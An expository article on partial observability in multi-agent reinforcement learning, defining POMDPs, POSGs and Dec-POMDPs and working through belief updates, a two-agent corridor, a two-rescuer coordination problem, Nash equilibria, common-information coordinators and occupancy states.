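# Partial observability in multi-agent reinforcement learning

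## Hidden states, observation functions and what each agent knows

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is called the environment. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, so the outcome of one agent's action depends on what the others do. In most such problems, no agent sees everything that matters. A poker player can't see the other players' hands, a delivery robot can't see around the corner, and a unit in a strategy game sees only the ground near it. Researchers call these environments partially observable.

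*Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) distinguishes uncertainty about what will happen, what is currently the case, and what others will do. Partial observability is the second kind. A single agent can handle it with ordinary probability theory. The problem is harder with several agents, because what the others will do depends on what they have seen, and each agent sees only its own observations.

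In the formal models, the world state is the full description of the environment at one moment, which agents usually cannot see. The observation function is a deterministic or random rule that maps the world state, and often the last actions, to what each agent observes.

### One agent, with and without sight of the state

The simplest model has one agent and hides nothing. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of

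- a set $S$ of world states and a set $A$ of actions,
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$,
- a reward function $R$,
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less,
- a distribution $b_0$ over the state in which things start.

The agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and observes again. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The agent therefore needs no memory, and its policy, the rule it acts by, can be a table that maps each state to an action.

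Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A corridor has a left, a middle and a right cell. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right cell earns 1 and ends the matter, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the middle cell, an agent that keeps trying to go right can expect

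$$V(M) = 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 0.9 \cdot V(M),$$

which gives $V(M) = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$. The same reasoning gives 0.857 from the left cell. The agent sees which cell it is in, so "go right" is all the policy it needs.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps everything in the MDP and adds a set $\Omega$ of observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but never $s'$. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains that an agent that cannot tell two states apart may behave identically in both even where the best actions differ, and that knowing the best policy for every state would not help, because the agent does not know which state it is in.

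Memory can at least partly compensate for partial observability. The agent's history at time $t$ is its own sequence of observations and actions so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, and a policy in a POMDP maps histories to actions or to distributions over actions. The agent's memory differs from the world state, though the literature uses "state" for both. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses separate symbols for the world state, the observation and the agent's internal state, and treats the MDP as the special case in which all three are the same.

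Histories grow without limit, so it helps to have a summary. The belief is a probability distribution over the world state given the history, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. Suppose the agent holds belief $b_t$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Updating takes two steps. The agent first works out where the action is likely to have taken the world, before looking at the new observation:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s).$$

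Then it applies Bayes' rule. Each candidate state gets weight in proportion to how well it predicts what the agent has just observed:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar b(s'')}.$$

The denominator is the overall probability of observing $o$, and it makes the new belief sum to 1. The derivation uses the Markov property twice, assuming that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the observation depends only on the new state and the action just taken. Without both assumptions, the old belief would not be enough to replace the whole history.

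Garrido-Merchán's numerical example has an object in one of two rooms. It does not move, the agent starts at fifty-fifty, and a sensor names the correct room with probability 0.85. A first reading of "left" gives the left room a weight of $0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$ and the right room a weight of $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$. Dividing by the sum of the two,

$$b_1(\text{left}) = \frac{0.425}{0.425 + 0.075} = 0.85.$$

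A second reading of "left" raises this to $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.970$. If a third reading says "right", it cancels one of the earlier two and the belief falls back to 0.85. The prediction step changes nothing in this example because the object doesn't move. If the object instead switches rooms with probability 0.1 between readings, earlier readings become less informative about where it is now. The prediction step then lowers the belief from 0.85 to $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.78$, and the second "left" raises it to about 0.953 instead of 0.970.

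A single agent that remembers only its belief can do as well as one that remembers its whole history. Garrido-Merchán credits this result to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). It turns a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two world states.

### Several agents

The general model with several agents is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). It is a tuple

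$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, \{\Omega_i\}, T, O, \{R_i\}, \gamma, b_0 \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of world states, and $b_0$ is the distribution over the first one.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive. One observation per agent makes a joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$.
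- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function. It depends on the joint action, so no agent controls the world alone.
- $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the observation function. It gives the probability of a whole joint observation, and agent $i$ receives only the component $o_i$.
- $R_i(s, a)$ is the reward of agent $i$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before.

At each step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, the world moves to a new state, and each agent gets its own observation and reward. Agent $i$'s history $h_i$ contains only its own observations and actions.

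The other models are special cases of the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). If all agents have the same reward function, it is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team. If every agent observes the world state, it is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. If there is only one agent, it is a POMDP.

| Model | Agents | Rewards | What each agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
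| MDP | one | its own | the world state |
| POMDP | one | its own | an observation |
| Markov game | several | one per agent | the world state |
| POSG | several | one per agent | its own observation |
| Dec-POMDP | several | shared | its own observation |

A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ has one policy per agent, each mapping that agent's history to an action or to a distribution over actions. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect when everybody follows $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everybody except $i$. A best response of agent $i$ is a policy that does as well as any other against $\pi_{-i}$:

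$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ can find a best response by solving a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state includes both the world state and the other agents' memories.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, recall that John Nash defined the idea in 1950 and proved that equilibria always exist. His proof covers finite games in which players may randomise, including POSGs with finite sets and a fixed number of steps. The existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that players will reach it, and Milionis and colleagues prove a broad negative result about whether dynamics, the rules by which players adjust over time, can be relied on to do so.

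For a team, the natural goal is the joint policy with the highest shared reward. Such a policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that gained by deviating would raise the whole team's reward, which is already as high as it can be. But a Nash equilibrium doesn't always have the highest shared reward, as Garrido-Merchán shows with a one-step game. For example, two agents might each choose 0 or 1, with the team getting 0 if both choose 0, 10 if both choose 1, and −5 if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since either agent would lower the reward to −5 by switching alone, and this would hold even if the reward for both choosing 1 were a million. Reaching an equilibrium is therefore a rather weak result for a team, though it can be a strong one in a game with opposed interests.

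### Two agents in a corridor

Now suppose two agents occupy the same three cells, and each sees its own cell and the cells next to it. An agent at one end cannot see the other end, but it can infer whether the other agent is there. If the agent at the left end sees nobody else in the left or middle cell, the other agent must be on the right. The problem is therefore not partially observable. A limited view makes a problem partially observable only if an agent cannot infer the rest of the state from what it sees.

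The right cell also has a lamp, which is on or off. An agent can see it from the middle and right cells, but not from the left. A world state consists of each agent's cell and whether the lamp is on. The agents cannot share a cell, so there are six placements and twelve states. Each agent can go left, stay or go right, and a move fails if it runs into a wall, an occupied cell, or a cell that the other agent is entering at the same moment. The lamp flips with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agents do. Both agents receive 1 for a step in which either is in the right cell with the lamp on, −1 if either is there with the lamp off, and 0 otherwise. Because their rewards are always equal, this POSG is a Dec-POMDP. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, agent 1 is on the left, agent 2 is in the middle, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off.

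An observation has three entries: the agent's own cell, the other agent's cell, and the lamp. A dash marks an entry that is out of view.

| State | Agent 1 is | Agent 2 is | Lamp | Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | middle | on | left, middle, – | middle, left, on |
| 2 | left | middle | off | left, middle, – | middle, left, off |
| 3 | left | right | on | left, –, – | right, –, on |
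| 4 | left | right | off | left, –, – | right, –, off |
| 5 | middle | left | on | middle, left, on | left, middle, – |
| 6 | middle | left | off | middle, left, off | left, middle, – |
| 7 | middle | right | on | middle, right, on | right, middle, on |
| 8 | middle | right | off | middle, right, off | right, middle, off |
| 9 | right | left | on | right, –, on | left, –, – |
| 10 | right | left | off | right, –, off | left, –, – |
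| 11 | right | middle | on | right, middle, on | middle, right, on |
| 12 | right | middle | off | right, middle, off | middle, right, off |

Agent 1 receives the same observation in states 1 and 2, so it cannot tell them apart, but agent 2 can because its observations differ. In states 5 and 6 the roles are reversed. Each agent has ten possible observations for twelve states, and which states it confuses depends on its position.

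An agent can resolve some of this ambiguity if its policy uses past observations as well as the current one. Suppose agent 1 stands in the middle, sees that the lamp is on, and steps left, while agent 2 stays in the right cell whatever the lamp does. Agent 1 now observes "left, –, –" at every step, as it would if the lamp had been off, but its history still makes "on" more likely. Its belief that the lamp is on is 0.9 one step after it last saw the lamp, 0.82 after two steps and about 0.76 after three, and it continues to drift towards 0.5.

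Agent 1 can also learn about the lamp by watching agent 2, but the single-agent method starts to fail here. At the start, agent 1 gives "on" a probability of 0.5. Suppose agent 2 goes right if the lamp is on and stays put if it is off. If agent 2 then vanishes from view, agent 1 knows that the lamp was on a moment ago, and its belief rises to 0.9. But if agent 2 always goes right, agent 1 gets the same observation and its belief should stay at 0.5. The transition and observation functions are identical in both cases, and only agent 2's policy differs. This begins to show why a belief over the world state alone is no longer enough with two agents.

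If the agents could pool their observations, they would know the world state, because every row of the table has a different pair of observations. At least one agent always stands in the middle or on the right, so at least one always sees the lamp. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the online copy of a 2000 conference paper, call a Dec-POMDP a decentralised MDP, or Dec-MDP, if the current observations of all agents together determine the world state. The name can mislead, because no agent sees the state and nobody pools the observations during play; only an outsider who collected them all could work out the state.

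This property fails if the agents may share a cell. Allowing this adds six states, and in two of them both agents stand on the left. The lamp is on in one of these two states and off in the other, but each agent observes the same thing in both. Sharing observations would then not always help, since in these states neither agent's observation shows whether the lamp is on.

### Kinds of observation function

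The corridor's observation function is deterministic, so each state produces one fixed observation for each agent. The two-room sensor is noisy. Barfuss and Mann make a related distinction between noisy observations, where there are as many observations as states but an agent can receive the wrong one, and hidden states, where there are fewer observations than states, so some states look alike. Repeated readings of a noisy sensor will eventually reveal an object that stays still, but repeated observations from the left cell will never reveal the lamp.

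A modeller can always move observation noise into a hidden variable of the world state, as Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*. For the two-room sensor, the world state can record both the room and whether the sensor is about to be right or wrong, and the transition function can redraw the second part at each step with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15. The observation is then a fixed function of a world state with four values instead of two, and the agent's situation is unchanged. Game theorists, who mostly write deterministic observation functions, therefore lose no generality. The difference may still matter for solution methods. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) distinguishes problems in which both transitions and observations are deterministic from "quasi-deterministic"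 ones, where only the transitions are.

Definitions also differ in whether the observation depends on the last action. It must if the agent has to do something to see, such as pointing a camera, or to hear, such as listening at a door. In some definitions, such as the one in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), the observation depends on the state alone. Kovařík and colleagues let it depend on the old state, the joint action and the new state. A modeller can also translate between these definitions by including the last action in the world state, though this makes the state set larger.

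With several agents, one agent's observation can also depend on the others' actions. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines a Dec-POMDP as observation-independent if no agent's observation depends on the others' actions at the same time step. This restriction is common and weaker than it sounds, because an agent can still change the world state now and so change what a partner sees later.

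Observation noise may be independent across agents or correlated. For example, two agents might each have a sensor that reports the correct room, left or right, with probability 0.85. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong with probability $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and they disagree with probability 0.255. If both look through the same fog and always err together, both are wrong with probability 0.15 and they never disagree. An agent cannot distinguish these cases from its own readings, and after one "left" reading it believes "left" with probability 0.85 in either case. But it should expect its partner to have read "left" too with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$ if the errors are independent, and with certainty if they are shared. Shared errors may therefore be better for agents that need to act alike, even though two independent sensors carry more information about the room.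 Garrido-Merchán defines the observation function over joint observations because separate functions for each agent, multiplied together, cannot express correlated noise unless the modeller adds a hidden variable for it.

According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), if transitions and observations are both independent across agents, and the agents' pooled observations determine the world state, then each agent can act optimally on its latest observation alone. If independence holds but the pooled observations don't determine the state, the paper conjectures that an agent needs its entire sequence of observations.

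Finally, a modeller has to decide whether agents see actions and rewards. An agent knows its own action, but Kovařík and colleagues note that it often does not know what the others did, or even which of them acted. It may not know its own reward either, like a thief who steals a wallet and does not look inside straight away. In the corridor, when agent 1 is on the left and agent 2 is on the right, the team's reward is 1 or −1 depending on the lamp. If agent 1 sees the reward, it learns how the lamp stood a moment ago and can mostly tell states 3 and 4 apart. Training algorithms routinely use rewards to improve a policy without giving them to the policy as input, so saying that "the agent receives a reward" does not specify whether the agent can act on it. Kovařík and colleagues also split each observation into a private part and a public part that everyone knows everyone has received, a distinction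 that matters most in games like poker.

### Where the models came from, and why definitions differ

The ideas come from game theory and control theory, which developed separately for a long time. In 1953 Harold Kuhn described games as trees of moves in which a player cannot always tell which position the game is in. Game theorists still use his tree form and his result that, for players who remember what they saw and did, randomising at each move achieves nothing that choosing a complete plan at random at the outset could not. The same year, *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) presented a model in which play moves between states that all players can see. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that two players with opposed interests have an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state, and Fink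 later extended the result to many players with arbitrary rewards, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

Åström's 1965 paper, from control theory, modelled one decision-maker who could not fully observe the state. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman extended that model to several decision-makers with a common reward in 2000 (journal version 2002). *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) gave an exact algorithm for partially observable stochastic games (POSGs), in which agents may have different rewards. An earlier symposium version, by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), describes a POSG with a fixed number of steps as a special case of Kuhn's tree games. Kovařík and colleagues later showed that unrolling their version of the POSG step by step gives a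 game tree, and that a game tree can be converted into such a POSG as long as players can keep track of time and do not forget.

Papers use the name "Dec-POMDP" for slightly different tuples. Bernstein and colleagues start from one known state, while others start from a distribution. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) includes neither a starting distribution nor a discount factor. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) defines the observation as a function of the state and the agent's index, without actions. If observations depend on the last action, the model also has to define what agents observe before anyone has acted. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does this by adding a separate first observation and an empty "null" action.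 Many papers don't specify it.

Most of these differences are cosmetic, but the definition of a history can matter. Bernstein and colleagues let policies depend only on past observations, and so does *ARMS* (2026), a paper on reward design for multi-agent learning. This loses no information when policies are deterministic, because an agent that knows its own policy can reconstruct its past actions. But *ARMS* uses randomised policies. An agent that picks an action at random and keeps no record of it may never be able to infer that action from its observations. In the corridor, such an agent would not know whether it stayed in the left cell by choice or because its move to the middle had failed.

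## Two rescuers with private signals: when private information is worth using

Garrido-Merchán works through a one-step team problem with two agents and two world states. A victim is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. Two rescuers each get a private signal that names the correct door with probability 0.8. The signals' errors are independent, and the rescuers cannot talk. Each rescuer then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and $p \le 0$ if they split up.

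The rescuers share one reward, so this is a Dec-POMDP. It isn't a Dec-MDP, because the two signals together don't determine where the victim is. The probability that both signals are wrong is 0.04, so two "left" signals raise the probability of the left door only to $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 0.941$.

A rescuer has four possible rules: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite of the signal. If both follow, they both find the victim with probability 0.64, both go wrong with probability 0.04 and split up with probability 0.32. The team can expect

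$$0.64 \cdot 10 + 0.04 \cdot (-10) + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p.$$

If they instead ignore their signals and both enter a door they agreed on beforehand, they never split up, but the door is right only half the time, so their expected reward is 0. The same calculation works for all sixteen pairs of rules.

| Rules of the two rescuers | Pairs | Expected score | With $p=-2$ | With $p=-20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
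| both follow | 1 | $6+0.32p$ | 5.36 | −0.4 |
| both always enter the same door | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one follows, one always enters one door | 4 | $3+0.5p$ | 2 | −7 |
| one follows, one does the opposite | 2 | $0.68p$ | −1.36 | −13.6 |
| they always enter different doors | 2 | $p$ | −2 | −20 |
| one does the opposite, one always enters one door | 4 | $-3+0.5p$ | −4 | −13 |
| both do the opposite | 1 | $-6+0.32p$ | −6.64 | −12.4 |

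When $p$ is zero or negative, one of the top two rows is always best, and which one changes at $p = -6/0.32 = -18.75$. The rescuers should therefore follow their signals when the penalty is −2 and ignore them when it is −20. Randomising doesn't help, because a random rule only averages over the rows of the table.

A planner who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would score 6 on average, whatever the penalty for splitting up. The signals agree with probability 0.68, and sending both rescuers to the indicated door is then worth about 8.82. When the signals conflict, each door is equally likely to be correct, so the planner can expect 0. A planner with only one of the signals would also average $0.8 \cdot 10 - 0.2 \cdot 10 = 6$, so the second signal doesn't raise the expected score. Each rescuer therefore knows enough to score 6 on average if the other goes to the same door. When both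 follow their own signals, they score less than the planner only by the expected penalty for splitting up.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that the cost of miscoordination, and not the quality of the information, decides whether private information is worth using. That seems too strong, since the example holds the quality fixed. If each signal is correct with probability $q$, following is worth $10(2q-1) + 2q(1-q)p$, and the switch comes at

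$$p = -\frac{5(2q-1)}{q(1-q)}.$$

This is about −4.2 for $q=0.6$ and about −44 for $q=0.9$. With a penalty of −20, raising the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 would make following the signals worth 4.4, so they would be worth using again. Agents that ignore their observations have not necessarily failed to learn, and it is worth checking the penalty before deciding that they have.

A single message would also solve the rescuers' problem, since one could name a door and the other could go there. But agents that can talk don't always coordinate successfully. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong et al., 2026) tested eight language models on decisions drawn from legal, financial, medical and software documents. On average, success rates were 22.9 percentage points lower when the decisive facts were split among a team that could exchange messages than when one model had them all.

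### Predicting what the other rescuer saw

A single agent can summarize everything it has seen well enough with a belief over the world state, but a rescuer also needs to track what the other rescuer is likely to have seen. Suppose the penalty is −20. A rescuer who sees "left" believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left, whether the two sensors err independently or always err together. If the errors are independent, the other rescuer has also seen "left" with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and following the signals is worse than ignoring them. If the sensors always err together, the other rescuer has certainly seen "left" too, so the rescuers never split up when they follow their signals, and following earns 6 and is the best policy.

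A rescuer also has to know how the other uses its own signal. Suppose rescuer 1 sees "right", the errors are independent and the penalty is still −20. If rescuer 2 always goes left, going left is worth −6 and going right −20, so rescuer 1 should go left even though that door is probably empty. If rescuer 2 follows its own signal, going right is worth −0.4 and going left −13.6, so rescuer 1 should go right.

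So rescuer 1 needs beliefs about the victim, rescuer 2's signal and rescuer 2's rule. But a sensible rule for rescuer 2 depends on what rescuer 2 expects of rescuer 1, which depends on what rescuer 2 thinks rescuer 1 expects, and so on without end. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) turns this regress into a formal model, the interactive POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the world state and a model of the other agent. That model can be as simple as "picks every action equally often", or it can describe a reasoner with its own preferences and beliefs, including beliefs about the first agent.

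With unlimited nesting, an agent can approach the right belief but never finish computing it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a finite level. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent, an agent at level 2 has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. If each level allows at most $M$ models, solving level $l$ requires solving on the order of $M^l$ single-agent POMDPs. An agent at any finite level may still mispredict a partner or opponent who reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi attribute this limit to self-reference, because an agent that was optimal without bound would have to model the other agent's model of itself.

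Deeper nesting changes nothing in the rescue problem. A level-0 rescuer assumes that the other picks a door at random. Following the signal is then worth $3 + 0.5p$ and doing the opposite is worth $-3 + 0.5p$, so this rescuer follows. A level-1 rescuer expects the other to follow, and the best reply to a follower is to follow. The same holds at every higher level. With a penalty of −20, two such rescuers score −0.4 however deeply they reason, although they could have scored 0. Interactive POMDPs are designed to find each agent's best reply to the expected behaviour of the other, but to score 0 both rescuers must change their rules together.

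### Equilibria that neither rescuer can leave alone

The pair that scores −0.4 is in a Nash equilibrium. A team's best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but the reverse doesn't hold, because an equilibrium only means that no agent can improve the team's score by changing its policy alone.

If rescuer 2 follows its signal, the team's expected reward is $6 + 0.32p$ when rescuer 1 also follows its own signal, $3 + 0.5p$ when rescuer 1 always chooses the same door, and $0.68p$ when rescuer 1 does the opposite of its signal. Following is best for every $p \le 0$, so "both follow" is always an equilibrium. With a penalty of −1,000, this equilibrium is worth −314. The rescuers would get 0 if both always chose the left door, but if only one of them switched to "always left", the team would get −497. The gap between this equilibrium and the optimum grows without limit as the penalty grows.

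A team can also make the opposite mistake and ignore signals that it should use. If both rescuers always go left and one starts to follow its signal, the score changes from 0 to $3 + 0.5p$, which is a gain only if $p$ is above −6. For penalties between −18.75 and −6, ignoring the signals is therefore an equilibrium, although the team would score higher if both rescuers followed them. With a penalty of −10, a team can be stuck at 0 when following both signals would score 2.8.

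Rescuers that have learned an optimal joint policy may still fail with a new partner. With a penalty of −20, "both always left" and "both always right" are equally good. Two teams that learned separately could settle on different doors and each score 0, but a rescuer from one team paired with a rescuer from the other would score −20.

Control theorists call the one-at-a-time method the person-by-person approach. It fixes the strategies of all decision-makers but one, finds that decision-maker's best response, then moves on to the next, stopping when nobody can improve. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, point out that the result is in general not the best for the team. If the rescuers start from random choices, the method leads them to "both follow" regardless of the penalty. Garrido-Merchán argues that several techniques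 for cooperative learning, such as starting from optimistic value estimates or being lenient about a partner's early mistakes, are best understood as ways to steer agents towards the better equilibrium. Unlike these techniques, the two methods below guarantee that equilibrium, because they choose all the agents' rules at once.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Suppose the rescuers also hear a radio report that is correct with probability 0.6, and each knows that the other hears it. The report is common information, meaning that all agents know it and know that the others know it too. A rescuer's rule must now specify a door for each of the four combinations of report and signal, so each rescuer has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules, and there are 256 pairs to compare.

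Nayyar and colleagues reduce this work by imagining a coordinator who hears the radio but sees neither signal. Because the rescuers' actions should depend on their signals, the coordinator chooses a prescription for each rescuer, a rule that gives an action for each possible signal. Each rescuer has four possible prescriptions, so there are sixteen pairs. The two possible reports, "left" and "right", contribute separately to the expected score, so the coordinator can find the best pair for each report in turn, which takes 32 comparisons instead of 256.

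If the report is "left", sending both rescuers left is worth $0.6 \cdot 10 - 0.4 \cdot 10 = 2$, and having both follow their signals is still worth $6 + 0.32p$. With a penalty of −2, the coordinator tells them to follow their signals. With a penalty of −20, it sends both to the reported door, and the team gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get without the report. A radio report as accurate as a private signal would be worth 6, which is more than the two private signals together whenever splitting up is penalized.

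The method also works over many steps, provided that the agents share information by a fixed protocol and never forget what they have shared. They might share everything with a delay of a few steps, for example, or share only their actions. Write $m_i$ for what agent $i$ knows privately and $c_t$ for the common information at time $t$. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The coordinator holds a belief $\Pi_t(s, m_1, \dots, m_n)$, the probability of each combination of world state and private information, given $c_t$ and the prescriptions so far.
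2. The coordinator picks a prescription $g_i$ for every agent.
3. Each agent takes the action $g_i(m_i)$.
4. The world moves on, the agents receive new observations and share what the protocol requires, and the coordinator updates $\Pi_t$ by Bayes' rule.

This is a single-agent POMDP. Its hidden state is the world state together with everybody's private information, its actions are prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents have just shared. The coordinator's belief is therefore a sufficient summary, and the coordinator can plan backwards from the last step:

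$$V_t(\Pi_t) = \max_{g_1, \dots, g_n} \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}(\Pi_{t+1})\big].$$

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the agents can carry out any strategy of the coordinator and that the coordinator can reproduce any joint policy of the agents, with the same expected reward in both cases.

The coordinator doesn't have to exist. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kao and Subramanian, 2021) explains that every agent can do the coordinator's computation itself, since the computation uses only what all of them know. If they break ties in the same way, they all arrive at the same prescriptions. This ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Rescuer 1 doesn't have to guess what rescuer 2 believes about rescuer 1, because both hold the same $\Pi_t$ and both know that they do. Each rescuer uses its private signal only at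 the end, when it applies its prescription to that signal.

### The occupancy state

Without the radio, the rescuers share nothing but their knowledge of the problem and their plan. The coordinator then makes a single choice among sixteen pairs of prescriptions, which is the choice set out in the first table. The belief behind that choice is the occupancy state, the joint distribution over the world state and all agents' histories, given the policies used so far. After the signals arrive and before anyone moves, it has eight entries:

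| Victim | Both see left | Rescuer 1 left, rescuer 2 right | Rescuer 1 right, rescuer 2 left | Both see right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| right | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The top left entry, for example, is $0.5 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.8$. All the other probabilities follow from these eight entries. Rescuer 1 sees "left" with probability 0.5, and the probability that it sees "left" and the victim is on the left is 0.40, so its belief after seeing "left" is $0.40 / 0.5 = 0.8$. Both rescuers see "left" with probability 0.34, so when Rescuer 1 sees "left", Rescuer 2 does too with probability $0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68$. Separate beliefs for the two rescuers couldn't replace the table, because they don't include how often the signals agree.

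Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, use the occupancy state to plan for a team over many steps. The planning is central and happens beforehand, and afterwards each agent acts on its own history. At time $t$ the planner chooses a joint decision rule $\delta_t$, which maps each agent's history to an action. If $\xi_t(s,h)$ is the probability of world state $s$ and joint history $h$, the expected reward of that step is

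$$R(\xi_t, \delta_t) = \sum_{s,h} \xi_t(s,h)\, R(s, \delta_t(h)).$$

For "both follow", the sum has two entries of 0.32 that earn 10, two of 0.02 that earn −10 and four of 0.08 that earn $p$, which is $6 + 0.32p$ again. In a longer problem the planner then extends every history by the action that $\delta_t$ chose for it, $a = \delta_t(h)$, and by each possible joint observation $o$:

$$\xi_{t+1}(s', (h,a,o)) = \sum_s \xi_t(s,h)\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, O(o \mid s',a).$$

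This update is deterministic because the planner doesn't receive the agents' random observations and only tracks how likely each one is. The Dec-POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original Dec-POMDP.

They also prove that the best achievable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the occupancy state, a property that POMDPs share and many POMDP algorithms depend on. This let them adapt one of these algorithms to teams and prove that it finishes with an optimal policy. In the rescue problem, the property holds because the expected score of any fixed pair of rules is a weighted sum of the occupancy state's eight entries, and the best score is the largest of sixteen such sums.

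The occupancy state is a tool for the planner. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) stresses that players generally have no access to it during play. The same paper notes that it reduces to the world state in easier problems where everyone sees that state, and to an ordinary belief where all actions and observations are public. In *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023), Cunha, Castellini and colleagues describe the occupancy state as the view of a trusted third party who plans for all the agents. They extend the idea to games in which two players have opposed interests or one player commits to a policy first.

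### Where the cost goes

Both methods turn a problem with several agents into one with a single decision-maker. They pay for it with a very large set of choices. An agent with $k$ possible pieces of private information and $|A|$ actions has $|A|^k$ prescriptions, and the decision-maker has to pick one for every agent. Garrido-Merchán counts a few cases:

| Agents | Private observations each | Actions each | Prescriptions each | Combinations |
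|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

The last row is for a single step. Over several steps, the private information is a whole history, so the numbers grow much faster, as the tiger problem will show. The coordinator works best when most of what the agents observe is public, because public information doesn't enlarge the prescriptions.

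Later work has tried to make the choice easier. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) lets the planner choose the agents' decision rules one after another instead of all at once, and proves that the result is still optimal. But *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026), which studies games with opposed interests, still describes the equations as correct and the size of the decision space as the obstacle.

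### Learning without a model

Both methods need the transition function $T$ and the observation function $O$, which are usually unknown at the start of reinforcement learning. The occupancy state update and the coordinator's use of Bayes' rule both depend on them. A planner who didn't know that the signals are correct with probability 0.8 could not fill in the table of eight entries.

In the one-step problem this hardly matters. The rescuers could try each of the sixteen pairs a few thousand times, average the scores and keep the best, without learning how good their signals are. Trying every combination is infeasible when there are $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. Kao and Subramanian name the same two obstacles to using the coordinator in learning. The belief update requires the model, and the set of prescriptions grows very quickly as the private histories get longer.

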